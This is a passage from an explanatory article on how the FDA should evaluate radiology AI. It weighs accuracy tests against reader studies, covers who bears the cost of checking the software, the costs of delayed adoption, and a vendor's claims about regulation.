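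The American College of Radiology nevertheless suggested that testing the AI's accuracy on its own could replace studies of whether it improves readers' performance, if the FDA granted Harrison.ai's petition and limited the software to people qualified to read images without it. It reasoned that these users already have the necessary expertise. The eye-tracking experiment counts against this because its readers were also experienced, and people who can read a scan independently may not do so once an AI has given an answer.

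The college was more persuasive about who would have to check AI if the FDA reviewed less. Its members worried that the responsibility would shift to hospitals and practices, which receive no dedicated payment for this work. Large institutions might manage, but small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer. Manufacturers may also lack experience, since 502 of the 740 companies with an FDA-authorised AI device had only one, according to GigHz.

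One argument against requiring more evidence is that waiting can delay diagnoses. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year saw the same benefit, adopting AI a year later would mean finding about 140 cancers later, although some might never have caused harm. Reader studies are also artificial, and a generative model may have changed by the time researchers publish their results.

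In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai, which sells diagnostic AI, says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in the EU, the UK or the Asia-Pacific region, and blames regulation. Regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 radiology AI devices and American practices also face costs that insurers don't cover.

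Much of the disagreement is about which evidence must come first. A randomised trial of every update would be impractical, and accuracy tests may be enough for an update that barely changes the output or its typical errors. A new kind of advice, such as a full draft report, is different because nobody knows how radiologists will respond to its omissions. A reader study built around a few dozen of the product's real misses could detect a large effect without hundreds of thousands of patients. It would add much less delay than a randomised trial, especially if the manufacturer collected the misses during a silent trial already under way.
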